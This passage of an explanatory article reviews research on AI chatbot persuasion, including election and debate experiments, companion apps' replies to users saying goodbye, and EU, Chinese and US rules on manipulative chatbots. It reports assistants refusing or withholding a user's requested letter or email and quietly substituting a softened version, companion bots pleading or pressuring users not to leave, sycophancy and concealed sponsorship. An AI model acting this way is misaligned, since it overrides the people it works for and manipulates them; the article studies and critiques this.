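### Voters and their candidates

Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on an opinion that is harder to change, people's choice of candidate in a national election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the main experiment, in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. The chatbot was instructed to be respectful, stick to facts and tailor its arguments to the person's political preferences. It increased support for its candidate by two to three points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. By comparison, Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

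The chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policy rather than the candidates' personalities, and when they gave specific evidence or examples. Of the 27 persuasion strategies the researchers classified in the conversations, supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success. Chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, in the United States and in later experiments in Canada and Poland.

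Vargiu and Nai find some hope in people being most persuadable when the AI combined evidence with politeness. But the chatbots had instructions to be polite to everyone, so these results can't show how persuasive the same facts would have been without the politeness.

How persuasive facts are also depends on who seems to be supplying them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers told some people that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources on the other political side. This made ChatGPT less persuasive, although its instructions stayed the same. The result is hard to explain if people simply add up the claims they hear, though trusting a source isn't the same as having rapport with it.

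### Debate champions and a slower AI

Many of the researchers behind the 2025 experiments later compared AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants spent a median of 14 minutes discussing one of ten British policy questions by text message with a human or an AI, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

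The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
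|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied in less than a second. The debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To test whether length and speed mattered, the researchers limited some of the AI systems to messages of roughly human length and delayed their replies. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way).

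The limit also cut the number of factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from how much information it can deliver. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely. Once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, they detected no difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

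Extra claims seem to persuade people less when there are already many. The unrestricted AI made 25 more claims than the restricted one and moved people 4.2 points further, which is about 0.17 points per extra claim, compared with 0.3 in the earlier experiments. This comparison is rough because the AI systems and issues differed.

### What happened to the feeling of being understood

After each conversation, participants rated their partner on scales from 0 to 100. Limiting the AI lowered ratings of its argument strength and of how much participants learned, each by about 11.8 points. Their sense of being understood fell by 6.8 points and their enjoyment by 6.4, while the AI seemed 7.5 points more human. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign that the limit mainly affected information, not warmth or rapport.

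That reading is reasonable, but 6.8 points is not a small change. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, replacing a cold chatbot with a friend-like one added only about ten points. The questions differed, but shortening and slowing the AI's messages seems to have removed a good part of what a complete change of personality can add. A long, detailed reply may make people feel that somebody has taken their view seriously. The experiment therefore reduced both information and felt understanding, so it can't show that only information mattered. People may also rate a partner more generously on everything once that partner has convinced them.

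In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied on facts. The persuaders chose their own approach, so the comparison isn't randomised, but it agrees with the poor result for the deep-canvassing instructions. The paper also cites research in which adding high-quality, nonjudgmental listening to video conversations didn't make them more persuasive.

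In the fourth experiment, eighteen canvassers from a British fundraising company, which had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. The canvassers had to type, so they couldn't use their voices and faces as they normally do. They raised 6.6 pence more per person than a control conversation did, and the AI raised 21.3 pence more. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves in practice, but participants also found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, so either information or rapport could explain why it raised more.

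Information may also affect people's actions less than their opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their earlier finding that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. In September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversation, participants in the first three experiments rated the policies again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The fundraising conversations also had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

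### Knowing about the persuasion but not the errors

These experiments are weak evidence about unnoticed influence, because participants usually had good reason to suspect that someone was trying to persuade them. They rated a political position, heard arguments for one side and then rated the position again. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. They changed their minds anyway, like the share buyers who had felt the chatbot's influence.

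People did fail to notice when claims were false. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no connection with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling that they had learned a lot. A person can therefore know that a chatbot is trying to change their mind, consider its evidence carefully, and still not notice that a third of it is wrong.

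### One conversation with a stranger

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) criticise this style of research in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*. They argue that most experiments treat persuasion as a short-term response to a stimulus, whereas it develops over time and depends on what people think they are talking to. Few experiments measure beforehand whether someone sees the chatbot as an expert, a company's mouthpiece or a friend. If those beliefs affect how people receive an argument, researchers may credit the argument with persuasion that was due to the relationship.

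The evidence comes from transcripts of an earlier experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Some participants resisted because they thought the chatbot was naive. "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker," one told it. Such a person may dismiss a well-supported claim from the chatbot as they would one from a gullible friend, and counting the chatbot's claims can't measure this effect.

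The reply is that random assignment lets researchers identify a cause. Someone who has talked to a chatbot for a year and now shares its opinions may have learned them from it, or may have kept talking to it because it already agreed with them. Interviews and transcripts can suggest how a relationship shapes a person's response, but not what that person would have thought without it. Wardle and colleagues accept this strength of experiments and want other methods used alongside them. The two positions are compatible in practice, because researchers can randomly assign the relationship itself, as Kirk and colleagues did when they gave people friendly or formal chatbots for a month.

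For a single political conversation with a stranger, information is the better-supported explanation of persuasion. Instructions to supply facts persuaded people more than instructions to listen did, and an AI lost its persuasive lead when it could supply fewer facts. But rapport had little chance to matter in these conversations. Nobody had confided in the chatbot, and a question such as how to fund the railways involves many facts that most people don't know. Mira's decision about a budgeting service that costs nine euros a month depends on only a few facts, most of which she supplied herself, so her chatbot could hardly make 37 claims about it.

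Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that text messages can be unusually effective when they come from someone the recipient already knows, and that the AI's advantage over strangers might not extend to people their audience trusts. Their experiments can't show whether a chatbot that someone has confided in for months persuades more like a stranger or a friend.

<!-- Editor's note, not for print: the untailored comparison group in Lin and colleagues' experiment is left out. The only page reporting it (S3) is the supplement to an article that the research tool refused as not to be used, and I treated that refusal as covering the supplement. -->

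## When the pressure shows: goodbye messages and rewritten letters

Participants in the political trials could simply disagree with the AI, but some chatbots apply more pressure. Companion apps send pleading messages to users who want to leave, and assistants sometimes refuse to carry out a decision that contradicts what the user said earlier. Researchers have compared this open pressure with gentler or hidden versions, which helps show when people resist.

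### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the window, as they would to a person. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports farewells in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer ones. In long conversations the share could exceed half. A goodbye shows that the user is about to leave, and a company that earns money from ads and subscriptions has a reason to keep them there longer.

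The researchers then checked how six popular companion apps respond to goodbyes. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with each app's chatbot, which then received a goodbye such as "It's time for me to head out". Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies contained at least one manipulative tactic, from 13.5% on Chai to 59.0% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a well-being app called Flourish, produced none. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas said the number was "much, much larger" than the team had expected.

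No real user was leaving in the 1,200 "real farewells" that the paper's abstract describes. The most common tactic, suggesting that the user was going too soon, was also one of the mildest. A friend might say the same after only four exchanges. Other replies went much further, and some described a character physically holding the user back. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether companies planned these replies or the models learned them in training.

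### Staying longer without enjoying it

To see whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 Americans chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then send it a goodbye. Jessie answered with a friendly farewell or with one of five manipulative messages based on the apps' own. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange ending with one of these messages from an invented app. They rated how inclined they would be to stop using the app, from 0 to 100. The table combines the two experiments. The column for negative replies covers a sample of people who wrote back to Jessie.

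| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Time stayed | Messages sent | Negative replies | Wish to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | not measured | 45.6 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 4.1% | 43.0 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 32.6% | 73.8 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 10.9% | 60.2 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 6.4% | 47.9 |
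| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 20.8% | 70.0 |

The promise of one more thing kept people longest, for an extra 82 seconds, and annoyed them least. Some of that time comes from the form of the message, since anyone who asks "What is it?" has to wait for the answer. The paper reports up to 14 times as much engagement as after a plain goodbye, but people who got a plain goodbye wrote almost nothing, so even a few messages are a large multiple.

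Anger had a different effect. People angered by the reply tended to send more messages, but anger didn't explain how long they stayed. Many of these messages were probably complaints. One participant wrote, "You can't stop me." A company that measured engagement by counting messages would have included this resistance.

About three-quarters of those who wrote back repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely. One person offered to talk to the chatbot that had grabbed their arm "after 8:00 pm EST". People can feel obliged to a machine without believing that it has feelings. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) cites the Tamagotchi, a toy alien from 1996 that died if neglected. Owners looked after it even though they knew it wasn't sentient.

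Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. Like the link between anger and messages, these results are only correlations.

The arm-grabbing and needy messages raised people's wish to quit by 28 and 24 points. The promise of one more thing didn't raise it, and De Freitas and colleagues suggest that such subtle tactics may escape detection. Yet people rated all five messages, including the promise, as more manipulative than the plain goodbye. Some people apparently noticed the trick and didn't mind it much. The plain goodbye in this experiment was also curt ("Okay. That's all for now"), which may have put people off and made the promise look better by comparison.

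### Ten more minutes of conversation

If rapport increases influence, a message designed to keep people talking should work better after a longer conversation. De Freitas and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 1,160 Americans to talk to the companion for five or 15 minutes. It then answered their goodbye with either a plain farewell or the promise of one more thing.

The promise again kept people longer, but it worked about equally well after five minutes and after 15. The researchers found no evidence that the length of the conversation changed the tactic's effect on time spent (p = .978), messages sent (p = .861) or words written (p = .375). Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance if length did not change the tactic's effect.

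The experiment was also large enough to detect a substantial difference. If people's times varied as widely as in the first experiment, a rough calculation suggests that ten extra minutes of conversation changed the tactic's effect by at most about 20 seconds in either direction. The promise raised curiosity by similar amounts after long and short conversations (15 and 18 points out of 100), and it didn't make people expect to enjoy continuing.

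This result counts against the idea that rapport deepens influence, but only for one tactic and a small difference in conversation length. The researchers don't report whether people felt closer to the companion after 15 minutes than after five. The tactic they tested also probably needs little rapport, since a stranger can make people curious by breaking off mid-sentence. A plea such as "I need you" may depend more on the relationship, because few people feel guilty about leaving a chatbot they started using 15 minutes ago. De Freitas and colleagues accept that appeals to guilt might work better after much longer or more intimate conversations.

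*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, reports that the same responsiveness that encouraged users to confide in a chatbot also made some feel guilty about leaving it or pursuing relationships offline.

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), people with AI companions describe a gentler way of being kept in conversation. One man told his companion that he felt a bit down. Its reply made him feel better, and it then asked whether the feeling was a soft warmth or just relief. Another man's companion wished him a good day and said it wanted to hear that evening how it had gone. Such messages sound much less like pressure than a hand on the arm does, but they also encourage the user to keep talking.

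These accounts have no comparison group, so they can't show that attachment makes the tactics more effective. A better test would send the needy message to people who had spent a month with either a friendly or a formal chatbot, like those in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

### A letter that changed the decision

An assistant that has learned about a user can also work against what that user wants now. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects public reports of this. In one, a user asked for another image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant pointed out that the user had already announced several final attempts that day, called the requests procrastination, and refused. It gave too much weight to its picture of the user, unlike a sycophantic chatbot, which gives too much weight to what the user says now.

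To study the effect on people, Yang had 360 adults in the United States play an investor who had put $10,000 into a start-up. They ranked their three best reasons for backing it. Then they worked with an AI assistant on a letter recommending it to six other potential investors, and sent it. Sixteen days later in the story, the lead investor withdrew $6,000. Participants chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement explaining why, and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling their investment.

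The assistant's replies were all scripted, and participants were randomly assigned to one of six versions. One version wrote the cancellation letter. Another, without comment, supplied a letter that only suspended the investment. The other four replied without a letter, and participants had to repeat their instruction to get one.

| Assistant's response | Sent any letter | Sent a cancellation letter | Wanted suspension at the end |
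|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88.3% | 88.3% | 43.3% |
| Reminded them of their own top reason | 46.8% | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Questioned the decision in general terms | 55.0% | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Asked whether they wanted its view | 60.7% | 60.7% | 57.4% |
| Openly opposed going ahead | 59.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Supplied a suspension letter | 86.7% | 11.7% | 70.0% |

Far fewer people sent a letter when the assistant openly resisted. When it quietly supplied a different letter, almost as many people sent a letter as when it obeyed, but 45 of the 60 people in that group (75%) sent the suspension letter.

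Many people gave up on cancelling or changed their minds once the assistant objected, although reactance might have led them to insist. Some may have found the objection convincing. Others may have stopped just because they had to ask again, which would explain why even an offer of advice reduced sending about as much as open opposition did.

Reminding people of their own reason for investing didn't reduce sending measurably more than a general challenge did. The difference was 8.2 percentage points, and the margin of uncertainty included zero. This gives little support to the idea that shared history adds to an assistant's influence, though the history here was only a short scripted exchange.

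Real models also replace decisions in this way. In a separate test, Yang had a simulated founder talk with six models about plans to take a company public. The founder then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. The models wrote that email in only nine of 90 replies. They withheld it in 45, and in the other 36 they wrote one that merely paused or delayed the plans.

### Did they miss the change or accept it?

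At the end, participants said whether they now wanted to cancel or suspend the investment. Of the 45 who had sent the suspension letter, 34 wanted to suspend and 11 still wanted to cancel. Those 11 had sent a letter that contradicted their wishes, so they may have overlooked what it said.

The other 34 are harder to classify. Some may have read the letter and decided suspension was better. Others may have sent it without noticing the change and later given an answer that matched the letter. Some would probably have come to favor suspension anyway, as did 26 of the 60 people whose assistant followed their instructions.

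That obedient group also makes the evidence from the 11 less conclusive. Fifty-three of its members sent the cancellation letter and seven sent nothing. Even if all seven were among the 26 who ended up wanting suspension, the other 19 sent a cancellation letter and then said they wanted to suspend. Nobody had switched their letters, so a mismatch between letter and later answer doesn't prove that someone missed a switch. Some of the 11 may have accepted the suspension letter and then changed their minds again, or answered carelessly because the investment didn't exist.

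Yang didn't ask participants whether they had noticed that the letter differed from their request. Seven evidently had, because they sent a cancellation letter, which they could get only by asking the assistant to correct the letter's substance. It is less clear whether the others noticed. On seven-point scales, the group given the switched letter rated the assistant 2.57 for questioning their decision and 2.37 for trying to change their mind. Ratings were almost the same when the assistant obeyed (2.52 and 2.57), but they ranged from 3.9 to 5.0 when it resisted or offered advice.

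Participants with the switched letter therefore felt little opposition. However, someone who noticed the change and took it for a misunderstanding might give the same low ratings. The experiment shows that an assistant can redirect what people do without making them feel pushed, but it doesn't show how many failed to notice the change.

### Orders, polite suggestions and slips of the tongue

In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) directly measured how much people felt their freedom was threatened. They asked 158 people to imagine they were about to ignore good advice, for instance by ordering fries and a Coke after being diagnosed with high blood pressure. A chatbot then tried to correct them in one of three styles.

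The direct chatbot told them what not to do and what to do instead. The polite one might say that it respected their choice, then ask whether they had considered a salad. The third seemed to let a criticism slip by accident, with an "um" or a half-finished remark, before making a milder suggestion. Each person responded to two situations and rated the messages on seven-point scales.

| Response to the chatbot | Direct | Polite | Seemingly accidental |
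|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Said they would change their plan | 10.8% | 32.7% | 22.1% |

Some people resisted the direct chatbot even when they agreed with it. One admitted that its advice was correct but wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm". But anger was fairly low in every group, and people were describing what they would do in an imagined situation. The researchers had also told the direct chatbot that it didn't need to give reasons, whereas the other two could give them, so part of the polite chatbot's advantage may come from its reasons rather than its tone.

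The questions about threatened freedom included whether the message had tried to manipulate or pressure the person. All three chatbots had the same instruction to correct people's plans, yet people reported less pressure from the polite one. A low rating can therefore mean people found the attempt acceptable, even if they knew the chatbot was trying to correct their plans.

A chatbot can seem friendly and still provoke reactance, as the one with the seemingly accidental style did. One participant compared it to a "sarcastic friend", and another didn't want to disappoint it even though it was a robot. People found it more persuasive than the direct chatbot but about as threatening to their freedom. The polite chatbot provoked less resistance, but several people found it bland, and one said they would probably just forget its message.

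### Avoiding resistance without rapport

These experiments suggest that reactance offers people only limited protection. It made some people reject advice, but others argued with a chatbot they were trying to leave, and many would-be investors never sent their cancellation letter after the assistant objected. People also don't always resist tactics they recognise as manipulative, such as the promise of one more thing.

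A chatbot can avoid provoking resistance through politeness, concealment or rapport, and not all of these require a relationship. Politeness makes a visible request easier to refuse. Concealment keeps people from knowing there is anything to refuse, as when Yang's assistant supplied a different letter without saying so. Rapport would lead people to interpret a visible request as concern from someone on their side. Rapport has the weakest support in these experiments, since neither ten more minutes of conversation nor a reminder of a shared history measurably increased the chatbot's influence.

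Mira didn't object to the budgeting service, perhaps because the chatbot had suggested it gently, because it may have left out a fee, or because it had seemed to understand what she was going through.

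## Laws and company rules against covert influence

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause significant harm, so a chatbot can break the law without ever seeming pushy. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The European Commission has published guidelines that explain the ban with examples (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). They aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the law means.

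The ban applies only to systems that meet every condition, so it is narrower than either philosophical account of manipulation. A company can manipulate people without breaking the ban if nobody is likely to suffer significant harm.

### The conditions of the EU ban

The system must use at least one of three kinds of technique. Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, such as an image shown too briefly to notice. Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, often by exploiting a bias or a vulnerable moment. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

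The European Commission counts influence as manipulation even if people are aware of it but can't resist it, so Zaire's understanding of the baby advertisements would not rule out manipulation. It also includes manipulation that nobody planned, which a system learned from examples in its training data or because manipulating people earned it better ratings. This position on intention is closer to Klenk's account than to that of Susser and colleagues.

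However, the guidelines exempt manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", provided the company has taken precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. It is unclear what counts as incidental. For example, a model that flatters people because flattery earned good ratings could be classed either way.

The technique must also materially distort behaviour by substantially reducing a person's ability to make an informed decision. To make one, people need to know their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might be affecting them. Most of the steered shoppers in the book experiment reported no bias, so many of them may not have known how the system was affecting them.

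The European Commission draws on EU consumer law, under which even accurate information can mislead people if a trader presents it in a distorting way. This could matter for a chatbot that praises one book and describes four others accurately but without enthusiasm.

The distortion must cause the person to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. An experiment with a comparison group can estimate how often this happens, but regulators don't have to wait for it to happen. They can ask whether the technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average person in the group it affects. If a chatbot tailors its messages closely to one user, they can consider the effect on that user instead.

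Finally, the decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Regulators consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable those people are. Companies are not responsible for harm from outside causes that they could not reasonably have foreseen.

Two of the Commission's examples show that whether the ban applies to a companion chatbot depends on harm. In the first, which illustrates the psychological harm the ban covers, an app uses human-like features and emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which encourages addiction-like behaviour and could lead to suicidal behaviour. In the second, the chatbot is also human-like and keeps users more engaged, but the ban does not apply because serious harm or unhealthy dependency is unlikely. The law therefore permits a company to design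 a chatbot that people grow fond of, provided it is unlikely to cause such harm.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce the ban and can act on their own initiative or after a complaint. The Commission wants them to interpret the ban narrowly, partly because the fines are so high.

### A hidden sales pitch and an agreeable assistant

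If a European shop used the Princeton assistant that was told to push certain books and avoid raising suspicion, those instructions would be strong evidence of a manipulative technique. The Commission treats persuasion as lawful when a system is open about its objectives, gives accurate information and helps people judge it for themselves, but this assistant concealed its objectives. In the experiment, it also changed people's decisions.

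The case would probably fail on harm, because a disappointing seven-dollar novel does no lasting damage. Regulators couldn't easily get round this by adding up a million small losses. The number of people affected is relevant, but the guidelines also require the effects on individuals to be material and significant in each case.

An assistant with the same instructions that sold fraudulent investments could well fall under the ban. For books, consumer law is more likely to apply, because it prohibits misleading practices that could change a purchase decision and does not require significant harm. The same would probably be true of Mira's budgeting service if the company had hidden its fee. Article 5(1)(b) separately prohibits systems from exploiting a person's economic situation, which might cover someone with a pile of unpaid bills. But it also requires significant harm, which nine euros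 a month is unlikely to cause.

If an assistant flatters users because its training rewarded their approval, and not because its developer told it to steer them, a regulator would have to argue that it had learned a manipulative technique and that the flattery wasn't incidental. The developer's precautions would then matter a great deal. Since the GPT-4o episode in April 2025, companies can hardly claim that sycophancy is unforeseeable, so a regulator could reasonably ask whether they had tested for it.

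Most flattery would still fall outside the ban. If an assistant makes someone a little less willing to apologise after a quarrel, as in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the harm is real but probably not significant in the legal sense. The Commission gives a more serious example of a well-being chatbot that is intended to support a healthy lifestyle but exploits users' vulnerabilities and encourages them to exercise excessively without rest or water. The ban applies even if the provider never intended this, provided that certain users can reasonably be expected to follow the advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack. An agreeable assistant that encouraged someone to stop taking essential medicine might fall under the ban for similar reasons.

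### Rules about the relationship itself

China regulates emotional attachment more directly, through measures that took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026, Japanese translation) covers services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating while offering continuing emotional interaction. It excludes work assistants, customer service and similar tools that don't involve such interaction.

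Providers must not use psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that damage their legitimate interests. Nor may they design a service to replace social contact, control users psychologically or make them dependent. When someone asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not obstruct them by continuing the conversation. This seems to rule out several of the messages De Freitas and colleagues found on companion apps, including those that promise one more thing.

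The measures also prohibit providers from catering to users so much that users become emotionally dependent or addicted. In the Japanese translation, this seems to apply only if the user's real relationships also suffer. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) treats damage to relationships as a separate ground for the ban. The difference matters because such damage can be hard to show. Ibrahim and colleagues found little of it after people used a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks.

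If no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation or commits a serious one can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the service has harmed someone's life or health, the maximum is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). Authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which would probably deter a large company more than a fine.

Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps, responded by shutting down the personas that users had created, with only about ten days' notice. Some people had modelled these personas on dead relatives or partners. Just Security reports that the apps kept their general-purpose assistants, although a writing assistant can also become a confidant. Rules aimed at companion chatbots might therefore do little to protect someone like Mira, who confided in an ordinary chatbot.

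American laws focus more on disclosure and suicide prevention. California passed its companion-chatbot law, SB 243, in 2025. *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), an analysis by the California Legislature, describes the bill's purpose as addressing "emotional manipulation risks". But the law mainly requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial where a reasonable person might mistake it for a human, and to have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. Another analysis by the Legislature notes that lawmakers replaced independent audits with self-reporting, which lost the bill some support. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims says that users can still sue, and that the law may cover some chatbots not intended to be purely social.

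New York's law, S-3008C, imposes similar duties. It defines a companion partly by whether it can remember a user's history or send messages unprompted, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains.

| | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional manipulation | Bans manipulation that leads users to harm their own interests | No general ban for adults | No general ban for adults |
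| Notice that the user is talking to a machine | Required for everyone | Required if a reasonable person might be misled, and for known minors | Required |
| Dependence | Bans inducing it, requires warnings when users show signs of it, and reminds everyone after each two hours of continuous use | Break reminders every three hours for known minors | No general ban for adults |

Laws in Oregon and Washington will give minors further protection from January 2027. Just Security reports that they address specific tactics, such as messages that falsely suggest the user is abandoning the chatbot. The Federal Trade Commission asked seven companies in September 2025 how they evaluate the safety of companion chatbots, but nearly a year later the inquiry had not led to a rule, settlement or enforcement action.

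Time-based reminders would miss many of the relationships that these laws are meant to address. People in the trial by Kirk and colleagues became more attached with five to ten minutes of conversation a day, so they would never have seen a two-hour reminder. China's separate warning for users who show signs of dependence might have reached some of them, but only if the provider could recognise dependence in such short conversations. The required safety assessment doesn't evaluate emotional dependence as a separate category, so regulators may find it hard to tell how well providers recognise it.

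### What companies promise

AI developers have written standards that cover some of the same problems. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, which includes not flattering users. OpenAI also says it keeps advertisements separate from ChatGPT's answers. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, includes a test of whether Claude could comfortably disclose how it is influencing someone.

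These standards don't show how the models behave. OpenAI's rules already opposed sycophancy when it released the flattering GPT-4o update. In the book experiment, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic concealed sponsorship when told to. Their instructions stated that the shoppers had consented to deception, so this was not a fair test of the companies' standards. However, a dishonest shop could falsely make the same claim.

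Anthropic's test would help in Mira's case if the chatbot had information about a fee. It could check whether it would be comfortable telling her, "I suggested this service because the company earns money when you join." If not, it should disclose the fee or leave out the suggestion. The test helps less when a model has learned to take users' side, because the model may not be able to explain accurately why it agreed with Mira about her sister.

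OpenAI has promised to keep advertisements separate from answers in ChatGPT. If it did so consistently, users could not mistake promotions for references, as some did in the Michigan experiment. But the promise doesn't bind a shop that builds its own assistant on an OpenAI model and tells it what to sell.

### Disclosure, bans and separating advice from sales

Disclosure is the easiest of these approaches to check, since an inspector can see whether a notice appears. But a notice protects people from influence only if it changes how they judge the advice. There is little reason to expect this, since "Sponsored" labels did little to reduce steered book choices in experiments, and AI labels don't reveal what the chatbot's owner wants. Disclosure may be more useful for holding companies to account. If a company's assistant includes a statement that nobody is paying for its recommendations, investigators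 can check that statement against the company's contracts.

A more informative notice would include the fee, the cheaper alternatives and a statement that the chatbot had used Mira's worries to choose its words. She could still decide to sign up. Researchers would need to test whether such a notice changes what people choose.

Bans on techniques can protect people who never read a notice, but enforcing them requires more evidence. Investigators must show what the system did and how it affected decisions, and under the EU ban they must also show a likely link to significant harm. The company holds much of that evidence. An instruction to hide a promotion would be easy to interpret, but a tendency the model learned from millions of ratings might not appear in any document. In that case, regulators would need to test the model themselves, preferably by comparing it with a neutral version.

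The Chinese measures require some safety assessments before launch, while the laws in California and New York rely more on action after launch. An early assessment could detect a chatbot that keeps people from leaving, but it would be less likely to detect attachment that takes weeks to develop, unless the provider ran a trial that long.

Separating advice from sales avoids some of these difficulties because nobody has to prove that a user was unaware of the influence or was harmed by it. Instead, the company must ensure that payments don't affect the advice, including which alternatives the chatbot mentions and how favourably it describes them.

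An auditor could test this much as the Princeton researchers tested their shopping assistants. For each simulated customer, a program would randomly mark one of five suitable products as sponsored. If sponsorship had no effect, the assistant would recommend the sponsored product about 20% of the time. Roughly 530 conversations would give the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%. The auditor would also need to check how the assistant describes the products, because it could cast doubt on the sponsored product's competitors without changing its first recommendation.

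Separating advice from sales would do more than a label to prevent the sales tactics in the book experiment, but its effect depends on what counts as a payment. A company might take no advertising money and still train its chatbot to recommend its own subscription or keep people talking. It might also train on user ratings that favor agreement. The separation wouldn't stop a chatbot from telling Mira to ignore her sister, because a chatbot can give that advice without anyone paying for it.

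<!-- Editor's note, not for print: no page was supplied on OpenAI's Model Spec or advertising policy, on Anthropic's constitution, or on enforcement of Article 5. The short statements about the company standards rest on the section brief and earlier sections and should be checked against the originals. Whether any authority has enforced Article 5 is left out because nothing supplied here answers it. -->
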